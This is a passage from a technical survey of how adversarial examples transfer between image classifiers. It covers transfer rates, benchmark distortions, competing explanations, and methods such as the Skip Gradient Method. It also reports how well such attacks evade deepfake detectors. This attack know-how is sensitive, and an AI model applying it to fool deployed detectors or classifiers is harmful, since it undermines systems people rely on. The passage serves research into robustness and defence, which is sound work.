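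Adversarial examples transfer much less often to transformers than to convolutional networks. An attacker who uses a basic attack on a ResNet-50 therefore has a fair chance of fooling an older convolutional classifier but a poor chance of fooling a transformer. Improved attacks transfer considerably more often to both.

These rates are low compared with the earlier ones. In the 2016 matrix, 79% of the images built on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, more than twice the I-FGSM rate in the benchmark. The two studies used the same pair of architectures, but the 2016 perturbations were larger, the attack took 100 steps instead of ten, and the images and possibly the weights were different. A transfer rate such as 79% is hard to interpret without those details.

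### Why the weaker attack transfers better

FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 half as often as I-FGSM did, but it had a higher success rate on all twelve other models and defences. Wang and colleagues attribute this to I-FGSM overfitting its perturbation to the surrogate.

The size of the perturbation probably contributes too. Under the same L-infinity limit, FGSM usually changes the image more than I-FGSM does. FGSM moves almost every colour value by the full 16 steps, so its RMSD is close to 16, whereas I-FGSM leaves some values short of the limit.

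The 2016 study allows a rough check, because Liu and colleagues compared attacks at nearly equal RMSD. Averaged over the twenty pairs of different models, FGSM left an accuracy of 26.5% and the 100-step optimisation left 20.4%, so the attack with many steps transferred better. But a one-step attack that kept the relative sizes of the gradient entries transferred better than either, leaving 17.6%. These results do not refute the overfitting explanation, because the optimisation was not I-FGSM and the models were older. They do suggest that giving one-step and iterated attacks the same L-infinity budget is not enough for a fair comparison.

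Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that attacks produce perturbations whose sizes differ by orders of magnitude, so one attack may transfer better simply because it changes the image more. To correct for this, they ran each attack at full strength on VGG and Inception networks, then clipped every image to the same distance from the original. They repeated the clipping at limits from 0 to 150 steps per colour value.

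Clipping equalises the maximum change but may still favour some attacks. FGSM with a budget of 100 steps, clipped to 15, gives exactly the image it would have produced with a budget of 15. Clipping an iterated attack may give a less effective adversarial image than keeping it within the limit throughout, because its later iterations depended on changes that the clipping removed.

FGSM succeeded more often on VGG-16 than on the ResNet-50 surrogate, so at least 5.4% of the images fooled VGG-16 without fooling the model they were built on. Strictly, those images are not cases of transfer, because they were never adversarial examples for the surrogate. An attacker with only one attempt would test each image on the surrogate first and discard it if it failed, so the success rate on the target among images that fooled the surrogate is also worth reporting. For I-FGSM, this rate is nearly the same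 as the rate over all images, because almost every image fools the ResNet-50.

### Targeted transfer

For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues measured the matching rate, the percentage of images to which a model gives the attacker's chosen label. For each of their 100 photographs, they picked by hand a wrong label far in meaning from the true one, then optimised the image towards that label on one model.

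| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| ResNet-101 | 3% | 100% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 100% | 1% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The attack always succeeded on the surrogate, but no other model gave the chosen label for more than 4% of the images. The perturbations had an RMSD of about 23, the size at which most untargeted examples transferred. With an RMSD of about 31, the highest matching rate between different models was still only 5%. Even when the chosen label only had to be among the five most likely, the rate never exceeded 11%. The chosen label transferred far more often when each image was built using several models at once.

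One-step attacks are even worse at producing a chosen label. The targeted version of the one-step gradient attack reached the chosen label on its own surrogate for at most 1% of the images. A single straight line from a photograph passes through few classes, and the chosen one is seldom among them.

Models often give the same wrong label when an attack is untargeted. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 did so for 40% of the untargeted examples built on VGG-16 that both mislabelled. For ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet the figure was 13%, which is still high given that there are 999 wrong labels. Part of this agreement comes from a few very common mistakes. VGG-16 labelled 15% of its own adversarial examples "jigsaw puzzle", and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 each gave that label to 12% of them. This agreement does not help an attacker who needs a specific wrong label.

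The 2026 benchmark allows a closer comparison because it runs some attacks in both untargeted and targeted forms, with the same images, surrogate and perturbation budget. One of these, BSR, shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing each gradient. Untargeted BSR fooled VGG-16 with 96.8% of its images and ViT with 54.3%. Targeted BSR produced the chosen label with 27.2% of its images on VGG-16 and 4.4% on ViT, even though it ran for 300 steps instead of ten and succeeded every time on the ResNet-50.

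Success on the surrogate is again a poor predictor of transfer. An attack called SU produced its chosen label for 100% of images on the ResNet-50 surrogate but only 6.2% on VGG-16. Another attack, which simply raises the logit of the chosen class, succeeded for 57.2% of images on the ResNet-50 and 22.8% on VGG-16.

However, targeted transfer from a single ResNet is no longer negligible. L2T, the best attack in this part of the benchmark, learns which image transformations to combine at each step and had a targeted success rate of 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. The 2016 finding that target labels almost never transfer from a single surrogate therefore applies to the attacks of that time.

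### What distorts a transfer rate

Wang and colleagues include in their scores images that the target model mislabels even without an attack, and these may account for nearly the whole score on the adversarially trained model. Most untargeted attacks in the benchmark score between 39% and 46% on that model, whether they are strong or weak, and the lowest score is 38.4%. FGSM and I-FGSM differ by 18 percentage points on VGG-16 but by only 0.3 on the adversarially trained model.

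Wang and colleagues do not give the model's error on unchanged images, but this pattern suggests that it is about 38%. The targeted results also support this estimate. All but one of the targeted attacks produced their chosen label on this model for at most 0.3% of images. The exception, OPS, succeeded on 45.2% of images, but on only 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16. That result is odd enough to need an independent check.

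If b is the error on unchanged images and r is the reported success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that the attack actually spoiled is

(r − b) / (1 − b)

provided that the images the model got wrong before the attack stay wrong. With b at 38% and r at 39.7%, I-FGSM spoiled about 3% of the images that the model had labelled correctly. A reader who took the 39.7% at face value would think that adversarial training gives no better protection against this attack than an ordinary VGG-16 has. The corrected figure suggests that it stops nearly all of these transferred examples, at the price of many more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

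Randomised smoothing has a similar floor of about 26%. The correction also matters for small rates. For example, if ViT mislabelled 5% of the unchanged images, its 7.5% under I-FGSM would correspond to fewer than 3% of the images it had labelled correctly.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that every model labelled correctly, but such images tend to be easy to classify. Petrov and Hospedales kept only images that all five of their models labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence, to exclude images whose predicted labels random changes could easily alter. Success rates on such a set probably understate how often an attack would succeed on ordinary photographs. A good compromise is to keep all the images a given target labels correctly and report how many that leaves.

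Averages over several models can be as misleading as individual rates. The benchmark's average for I-FGSM is 27.7% with the white-box ResNet-50 column and 21.7% without it, while the averages for FGSM are 30.3% and 28.7%. Including the white-box result therefore shrinks FGSM's lead from 7 points to under 3. The distortion is greater for attacks built on four models, because four of the thirteen columns are white-box results. The simplest such attack averages 66.8% over all thirteen models and 52.2% over the nine it did not use.

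Measured transfer rates can also depend on which set of weights a model uses. Wang and colleagues note that recent versions of the ResNets in PyTorch's image library are more robust than the older ones because they were trained with stronger data augmentation. They recommend the newer weights, which the library now supplies by default, but do not measure the difference. An attack tested against the older ResNet-50 may therefore look better than a later attack tested against the newer one. It is harder to predict what happens when the surrogate uses the newer weights, since perturbations made on a more robust model may transfer either more or less often.

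Another problem is that many experimenters never save their adversarial examples as images. An attack computes colour values as floating-point numbers, such as 120.4, and passing these straight to the target model skips the rounding that an ordinary image file requires. Petrov and Hospedales point out that rounding can undo an attack, so that even the surrogate gives the right label again. For example, rounding removes a perturbation that changes each whole-number colour value by 0.4.

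Rounding probably causes little loss at a budget of 16/255, since it moves a value by at most half a step. It matters more for small perturbations, such as those from 2016 with an RMSD of just over 1. Saving as JPEG changes the values further because the format discards some detail. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every example as a PNG or JPEG file before testing it, as a real attacker would have to do.

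Comparisons between attacks should also account for computing time. Many newer attacks average the gradients of several altered copies of the image at each step, so ten steps may require hundreds of gradients. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report this computing time. They also found that several newer attacks transferred less well than older ones of the same kind under the same settings, which suggests that the original papers had compared them with weak baselines.

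## Why adversarial examples transfer

An explanation of transfer must also account for its failures, because the same attack can fool one model with most of its images and another with hardly any. Djilani and colleagues count at least ten theories and point out that researchers tested most of them under incomplete protocols, for example with very large perturbations or undefended target models. The proposed causes include similar weights, shared patterns in the training data, the number of adversarial directions, and measurable properties of the two models' gradients, and more than one of these explanations can be true.

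### Similar weights and gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in 2014 by extending their linear argument. The explanation has three premises:

1. Networks behave almost linearly, so a perturbation works by lining up with the model's weights.
2. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights.
3. A perturbation that lines up with one model's weights therefore also lines up with another's.

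According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Goodfellow and colleagues held that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches along the FGSM direction, so transfer depends on the direction of the perturbation. On this view, the attacker does not need to hit a precise point.

Liu and colleagues tested the second premise on their five ImageNet classifiers. In a linear model, the gradient of a score is the weight vector, so models with similar weights should have similar gradients. For each image, they computed the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of models, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was 0.03 or 0.04 between two ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and any other model, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and any ResNet. They concluded that the gradients are almost perpendicular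 and that the 2014 explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues had tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, does not hold for ImageNet models.

### How orthogonal gradients fit with aligned boundaries

Most of the large perturbations nevertheless transferred between these same five models. This is partly because a cosine of 0.02 is well above chance for images with 150,528 colour values. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average over 100 images would be almost exactly zero. The measured alignment is weak but systematic, which can be enough for a large perturbation to transfer.

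For example, when Liu and colleagues moved images along VGG-16's gradient to an RMSD of about 23.7, ResNet-50 labelled only 15% of them correctly. With a cosine of 0.02 between the two models' gradients, such a perturbation has a component of 0.02 × 23.7, or about 0.5, along ResNet-50's gradient. Perturbations computed for ResNet-50 fooled it every time at an average RMSD of 1.2, so 0.5 may be enough for some images. Smaller VGG-16 perturbations, with an RMSD of 1.55, have a component of only 0.03 by the same calculation, and ResNet-50 labelled 92% of those images correctly. The calculation is rough because it assumes that ResNet-50 responds linearly over the whole distance.

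A gradient describes only the slope at the original image, while transfer depends on where the decision boundary lies. Liu and colleagues mapped the boundaries of five models around a photograph of an anemone fish. They took a plane through the image, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other along a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded each model's label at each point. The five models' boundaries lined up well. The region with the correct label was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even for models whose own gradients pointed elsewhere. Along that gradient, all three ResNets first changed to the same wrong label, "orange".

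A toy version shows how this can happen. Suppose "cat" leads "fox" by 2 − u on the surrogate, where u is the distance moved along the surrogate's gradient. On the target model, "cat" leads by

2 − w − 0.02u − 0.02u²

where w is the distance moved in a second direction, at right angles to the first. At the original photograph, the two gradients have a cosine of 0.02. Moving along u changes the surrogate's label at 2 and the target's at about 9.5, where the squared term has taken over. A move of 3 therefore fools only the surrogate, and a move of 10 fools both.

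The target's label also changes at about −10.5, when the attacker moves backwards. The real map also had a label change in this direction. Moving backwards along VGG-16's gradient at first made the true label more probable, but it reached the boundary much sooner than moving in the random direction. In a purely linear model, moving backwards would never change the label.

The map also showed a small hole in the region that VGG-16 labels correctly, and the other models had no matching hole. A small perturbation that lands in such a hole fools only VGG-16. One plane through one photograph cannot show how common these holes are, but they would help explain why small perturbations so rarely transfer. Overall, the evidence favours a weaker version of the 2014 explanation, in which models are sensitive to some of the same directions but have quite different gradients at any given image.

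### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Separately trained networks might be sensitive to the same directions because of the data they learned from. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this argument, which has four premises:

1. Image collections contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.
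2. Ordinary training makes networks use these patterns, because it rewards anything that improves accuracy.
3. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns.
4. An attack on one network changes these patterns, and so misleads other networks that use them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the feature is useful if the average of

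y · f(x)

over the data is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget for each image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ)

A non-robust feature is useful for classification but does not remain useful under small adversarial perturbations. Suppose every cat photograph contained a faint checkerboard of plus and minus one 8-bit step, and every dog photograph contained the reverse. The pattern would identify every animal, but an attacker with a perturbation budget of 2/255 could reverse it in any photograph.

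To test the first two premises, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove such patterns from CIFAR-10. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which should rely mostly on robust features, to rebuild each training image x. They started from a random training image and adjusted its pixels until the activations in the network's last layer before the logits matched those for x. The new image kept the features that the network used, while anything left from the starting image was unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network normally on the rebuilt images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained ResNet-50.

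| Training images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with the adversarially trained model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with the ordinary model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the first set of rebuilt images resisted attacks far better than one trained on the original photographs, even though its training included no adversarial examples. At the smaller perturbation budget, its accuracy stayed at or above about 48% under a stronger attack that used up to 2,500 steps of PGD. So vulnerability depends on what the training images contain as well as on how the network learns.

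### Learning from relabelled images

The best-known experiment in the paper asks whether a network can learn from the imperceptible patterns alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, then used it to change every training image:

1. Pick a wrong class t for the image.
2. Run 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the ResNet-50 predict t.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label t.

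To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. A picture that plainly shows a cat may have the label "dog", and only the perturbation connects the image to that label. A new network was trained on these images and tested on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

When t was picked at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, t was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn to call cats "deer" and get every test photograph wrong. The new network labelled 43.7% correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones. Those groups are very unequal in size, so the CIFAR-10 figures are easier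 to interpret.

A control experiment helps to rule out the possibility that the procedure itself produced this result. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the network trained on the shifted labels classified only 5.8% of the test photographs correctly and gave the shifted label to 65.5%, because it had learned from the visible shapes. The perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 evidently contain information about the real classes that the perturbations from the adversarially trained network lack.

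To test the third premise, they trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with the ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also attacked normally trained networks of the same five designs with adversarial examples built on the ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from the ResNet-50's patterns were also easier to fool with these examples, including in targeted attacks, where the other network had to give the chosen label. One would expect this if transfer depends on learning the same patterns. But the result is a correlation across only five architectures, and an architecture may score high on both measures for some other reason, such as being similar to a ResNet.

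Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of one dataset. If so, networks trained on different photographs of the same animals should still learn the same patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary features, arguing that a network should then be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This criticism matters less for transfer, which only requires classifiers trained on labelled photographs to pick up the same patterns.

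### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples can exist without such patterns being shared. He attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using ten more ResNet-18s trained from different random weights. At each step the attack lowered the sum

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, t the chosen wrong label, y the true label and fᵢ one of the ten others. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Nakkiran then tried the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels, and tested the resulting network against both the true and the shifted labels.

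| Attack and budget | Fools the attacked network | Same wrong label on a new network | Relabelling: true labels | Relabelling: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks almost always fooled the target network, but the images from Nakkiran's attack hardly transferred, even to a network with the same architecture and training data. A new network trained on these images also learned almost nothing about the true classes. Nakkiran concludes that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how the attacker looks for them.

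He gives a second example in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier could withstand L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9, or 45% of the distance from black to white. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, and perturbations of up to 0.01 then changed its answer for almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the weakness came from overfitting.

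In their reply, published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing bugs will not remove them all. They also argue that the result supports their account of transfer, because the examples that failed to transfer also failed to train an accurate classifier. When they added Nakkiran's images to their comparison of learning and transfer, the new point fell close to the existing trend.

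The reply is largely convincing on transfer, but the new evidence is less independent than it looks. The adversarial images' failure to transfer and their failure to train an accurate network both result from the same design choice. Nakkiran's attack leaves out patterns of the wrong class, and its second term also rewards patterns that make other ResNet-18s more confident of the true class. A new network trained on those images will tend to connect such patterns with the shifted label, which probably helps to explain why its accuracy on the true labels was well below the 10% expected from guessing.

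His PGD results also show that the size of the relabelling effect depends on the setup. At 8/255, the new network followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns (40.4% to 23.7%), whereas Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite in their version. The hidden patterns still raised accuracy far above what visible shapes alone would give.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still draws this distinction. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use features of the data, and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Such examples should rarely transfer, so an attacker with only a surrogate model would do better to look for examples that do use features of the data.

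### Overlapping adversarial subspaces

The third explanation is that an image can become adversarial by moving in many independent directions, and that the spaces these directions span for two models are large enough to overlap. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested this by looking for mutually orthogonal directions that each fool the model on their own.

A linear approximation of the loss shows why several perpendicular adversarial directions can exist. Suppose an L2 perturbation of length ε along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as the attacker needs. A perturbation of the same length then raises it enough in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 1/5. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the attacker can have up to 25 such directions, since 25 × (1/5)² = 1. In general,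 a perturbation budget k times larger than necessary allows about k² of them.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the 2017 paper found that the adversarial examples that transferred formed a 25-dimensional space, and that the two models' boundaries lay at similar distances from ordinary images along adversarial directions. Djilani and colleagues list the budget in these tests as an L2 distance of 4, which is equivalent to changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by a seventh of the full range. The argument above implies that a smaller budget would leave fewer dimensions.

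The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) repeats the conclusion that higher-dimensional subspaces overlap more, but dimension alone cannot fully explain the overlap. Two 25-dimensional spaces chosen at random among 784 dimensions would meet only at the original image, so if the spaces of two trained networks share many dimensions, something must have aligned them. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the shared directions are the non-robust features that both networks learned, which would make the overlap a consequence of the second explanation.

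*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* also considers a pessimistic hypothesis, that adversarial examples will transfer between any two models that are accurate but not robust. Nakkiran's images contradict the strictest reading of this, because they fool one accurate, non-robust ResNet-18 but not another. An attacker would have no reason to build such images, so the hypothesis still holds as a practical warning. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still uses the 25-dimension estimate when it argues that testing a system against every overlapping subspace may be infeasible. Dimension counts from small MNIST networks are a weak basis for estimates about a ResNet-50, whose input has 192 times as many values.

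### Alignment, sensitivity and variability

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* does not ask where shared weaknesses come from. It relates the transfer rate to three quantities: how well the two models' gradients align, how sensitive the target model is, and how variable the surrogate is. The first two follow from a short calculation. If the attacker moves an L2 distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

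ε × ‖g_t‖ × cos θ

where ‖g_t‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. A target with a gradient twice as long suffers twice the rise from the same perturbation. Variability measures how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker trained it again on other data. When it is high, much of the surrogate's gradient is peculiar to that one model and will not help against another.

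Alignment alone cannot explain why transfer between two models works better in one direction than the other, because the cosine between their gradients is the same both ways. In the 2016 matrix, images built on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet much more often than images built on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152. Greater sensitivity in GoogLeNet would produce this pattern, and random noise also fooled GoogLeNet more often than any other model. Measuring gradient lengths would test this explanation more directly.

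The surrogate's variability is harder to separate from its similarity to the target. Djilani and colleagues describe this part of the theory as a claim that adversarial examples from surrogates with smoother loss surfaces transfer better. Adversarial training tends to smooth the loss, yet in their experiments adversarially trained surrogates did worse than ordinary ones against an undefended ResNet-50 and better against adversarially trained targets. So smoothness alone does not make a good surrogate. They also report that the theory was originally tested on MNIST and simple feed-forward networks, so its predictions for ImageNet ResNets need to be checked separately.

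### Shared backbone or shared training data

When researchers compare downloaded models, architecture and training data usually vary together. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied them separately by training 60 detectors to tell real pictures of faces from manipulated ones. They used every combination of six architectures (ResNet-34, two other convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

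For each detector, Mamede and colleagues perturbed 2,000 manipulated pictures, within a budget of 8/255, to make the detector classify them as real. They used a version of AutoAttack adapted to two classes and a second attack, CW-EOT, which uses a loss like Carlini and Wagner's and averages its gradients over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. They then tested each detector's images on every other detector, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors for each attack. They counted a success only if the target had classified the picture correctly before the attack.

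Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of pictures on average when the surrogate and target were the same detector. When they were different detectors, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. To isolate each factor, the researchers compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other recorded factors fixed. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each factor added to the success rate.

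| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Sharing a backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while sharing pretraining or training data mattered most for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a common backbone gives two detectors similar decision boundaries near an image, while common data lead different backbones to learn overlapping cues. If so, the first and second explanations of transfer are both partly right, and which matters more depends on the attack.

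A likely reason is that CW-EOT optimizes for perturbations that still work after the picture moves or changes slightly, and that push the detector past its threshold by a margin, so they depend less on the fine details of one network. The researchers did not measure gradients or internal representations, so this explanation is unconfirmed. They also trained each of the 60 detectors only once, so they did not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

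Training data may also matter more for these detectors than for ImageNet classifiers. A detector trained on swapped faces and one trained on edited faces have partly learned different tasks, whereas two ImageNet classifiers trained on different photographs still learn the same 1,000 classes. Overlap in training data did not guarantee transfer, however. CW-EOT's success rate between detectors trained on all four manipulations and those trained only on face editing was 13% to 14%, compared with 24% to 34% when the single manipulation was one of the other three.

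Adversarial examples also transferred when the surrogate and target had little in common. For each target, the researchers excluded every surrogate that shared its backbone or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. That left 30 or 40 surrogates, which with two attacks each produced 60 or 80 perturbed versions of each picture. For 64.5% of pictures on average, at least one version fooled the target. This is an upper limit on single-attempt success within the tested set, because an attacker would not know which version to send. The remaining surrogates could also still share the target's pretraining, which had one of the largest effects in the main comparison.

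### Predictions that separate the explanations

Each explanation makes a prediction that would count against it if it proved false.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Similar gradients | Small perturbations transfer most between the models whose gradients have the highest cosines. |
| Shared patterns | A new network can learn the true classes from relabelled adversarial images, and models fooled by the same image tend to give the same wrong label. |
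| Large subspaces | Models with more independent adversarial directions transfer more, even if they learned from different data. |
| Alignment, sensitivity and variability | When transfer is stronger in one direction of a pair, the easier target has longer gradients or the better surrogate is less variable. |

The results from Liu and colleagues partly support the gradient prediction. Small perturbations transferred more often between ResNets, which have the highest cosines. But VGG-16's small perturbations fooled GoogLeNet on 16% of images, as high a rate as for any pair of ResNets, although the cosine was only 0.02. VGG-16's perturbations were slightly larger than the others, and the rates are imprecise because they are based on 100 images.

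Comparing the wrong labels that models assign is a better way to tell shared patterns from chance overlap between their adversarial regions. If an attack adds a pattern that belongs to "dog", other models that have learned the pattern should also assign the label "dog". If the regions only happen to overlap, the other models could assign any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a new ResNet-18 assigned the attacker's chosen label to Nakkiran's PGD images in 52% to 83% of cases, which strongly favours shared patterns. On ImageNet in 2016, other models assigned the chosen label to at most 5% of targeted examples made with a single surrogate, although later attacks have much higher success rates.

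Liu and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on ImageNet images by moving them along VGG-16's gradient. When an image fooled two ResNets, both gave it the same wrong label 24% to 35% of the time, compared with 13% to 15% for a ResNet and GoogLeNet. Common wrong labels such as "jigsaw puzzle" account for some of this agreement, but the higher rate among ResNets suggests that similar architectures also learn more of the same patterns.

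No experiment described here measured all the proposed causes on the same models. A study could do this using ResNets and other classifiers, varying their architecture and training data independently. For each ordered surrogate-target pair, it would record the cosine between the two models' gradients, the length of the target's gradient, and how much the target's architecture learns from the surrogate's relabelled images. Comparing these measurements with the transfer rate at several budgets would show which of them still predict transfer after controlling for the others.

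## What makes examples built on a ResNet transfer better

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, untargeted attacks using the same ResNet-50 surrogate and the same perturbation budget of 16/255 have average success rates ranging from 27.7% to 91.2%. The attacks differ in how they compute the gradient and what they average it over, and some also change the surrogate's weights. One of the simplest improvements uses the residual blocks.

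### Paths through the residual blocks

As in the earlier formula for three blocks, each residual block multiplies the gradient by 1 + F′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and F′ from the residual branch. For a network with B blocks, from the first block's input z₀ to the last block's output z_B, the gradient of the loss is

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z_B × (1 + F_B′) × … × (1 + F₂′) × (1 + F₁′) × ∂z₀/∂x

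The last factor covers the layers before the first block. In a real ResNet each F′ is a large matrix, but single numbers are enough to show the structure. Multiplying out the brackets for three blocks gives eight terms:

1 + F₁′ + F₂′ + F₃′ + F₂′F₁′ + F₃′F₁′ + F₃′F₂′ + F₃′F₂′F₁′

Each term is one path the gradient can take back to the image, through either the skip connection or the residual branch at every block. A ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks, so it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths.

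The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) of Wu and colleagues multiplies the gradient by a number γ, at most 1, whenever it passes back through a residual branch. The sum for three blocks becomes

1 + γ(F₁′ + F₂′ + F₃′) + γ²(F₂′F₁′ + F₃′F₁′ + F₃′F₂′) + γ³F₃′F₂′F₁′

With γ = 0.2, a path through one branch keeps 20% of its weight, a path through two keeps 4%, and a path through all three keeps 0.8%. The path that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight.

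The whole gradient shrinks too, but this doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, so only the relative weights of the paths matter. Suppose every F′ in a ResNet-50 were 0.2. The sixteen factors of 1.2 would multiply to 18.5, and the path with only skip connections would contribute about 5% of the total. With γ = 0.2, each factor would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04 and the product would be 1.87, so the same path would contribute 53%.

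SGM does not change the forward pass, so the attacker still gets the surrogate's true loss and predicted label. It adds one multiplication per block to the backward pass, which takes almost no time. The attacker can combine SGM with FGSM, PGD or most other gradient attacks.

### What the Skip Gradient Method gains

Wu and colleagues started with a small experiment on the last three blocks of a ResNet-18. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with I-FGSM at 16/255 and tested the resulting images on VGG19, a convolutional network without skip connections. The success rate rose from 52.5% to 62.1% when the gradient skipped the last two residual branches. In a longer study of the method, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) point out that skipping every branch would leave a gradient with very little information about the image.

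The full method reduces the weight of every branch without removing any. The table shows success rates for ten-step PGD examples built on a ResNet-152, with γ = 0.2.

| Target model | PGD | PGD with momentum | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 45.0% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | 51.5% | 75.8% | 81.6% |
| SENet-154 | 29.4% | 53.1% | 61.8% |
| Inception v3 | 26.6% | 50.2% | 57.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 19.1% | 41.7% | 45.4% |

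Momentum, explained below, was already an established way to improve transfer, but SGM's examples transferred better to all five models. All three attacks fooled the ResNet-152 surrogate more than 99% of the time, so SGM improved transfer without making the attack on the surrogate less effective.

The success rate depends on γ. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.2, the success rate on Inception v3 was 44.8%. An attacker without query access cannot tune γ on the target model, but Wu and colleagues found that the best value depends mainly on the surrogate. It was about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. The attacker can therefore tune γ against another model they own and use that value on the unknown target.

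SGM also improves some white-box attacks. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM examples fooled the ResNet-152 they were built on 71.5% of the time, and adding SGM raised this to 76.9%. The true gradient gives the best direction for a very small step, and SGM did not help at budgets below about 2/255. Over a longer step, ReLUs switch on or off, which changes the F′ terms but not the 1s from the skip connections. This may be why the skip connections then give the more reliable direction.

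It is less certain why the altered gradient transfers better. Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information that different networks share. Wang, Mo and colleagues prove, for a model with two inputs and one residual block, that under certain conditions on the derivatives, some γ below 1 points the attack at least as directly away from the training distribution as the ordinary gradient does. The proof does not cover sixteen blocks with ReLUs between them, so the evidence for SGM is mostly its measured success rates.

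### Surrogate depth

Wu and colleagues also claim that examples transfer better when the surrogate has more skip connections, but their results only partly support this. The next table gives success rates against Inception v3, with γ = 0.5 for every surrogate.

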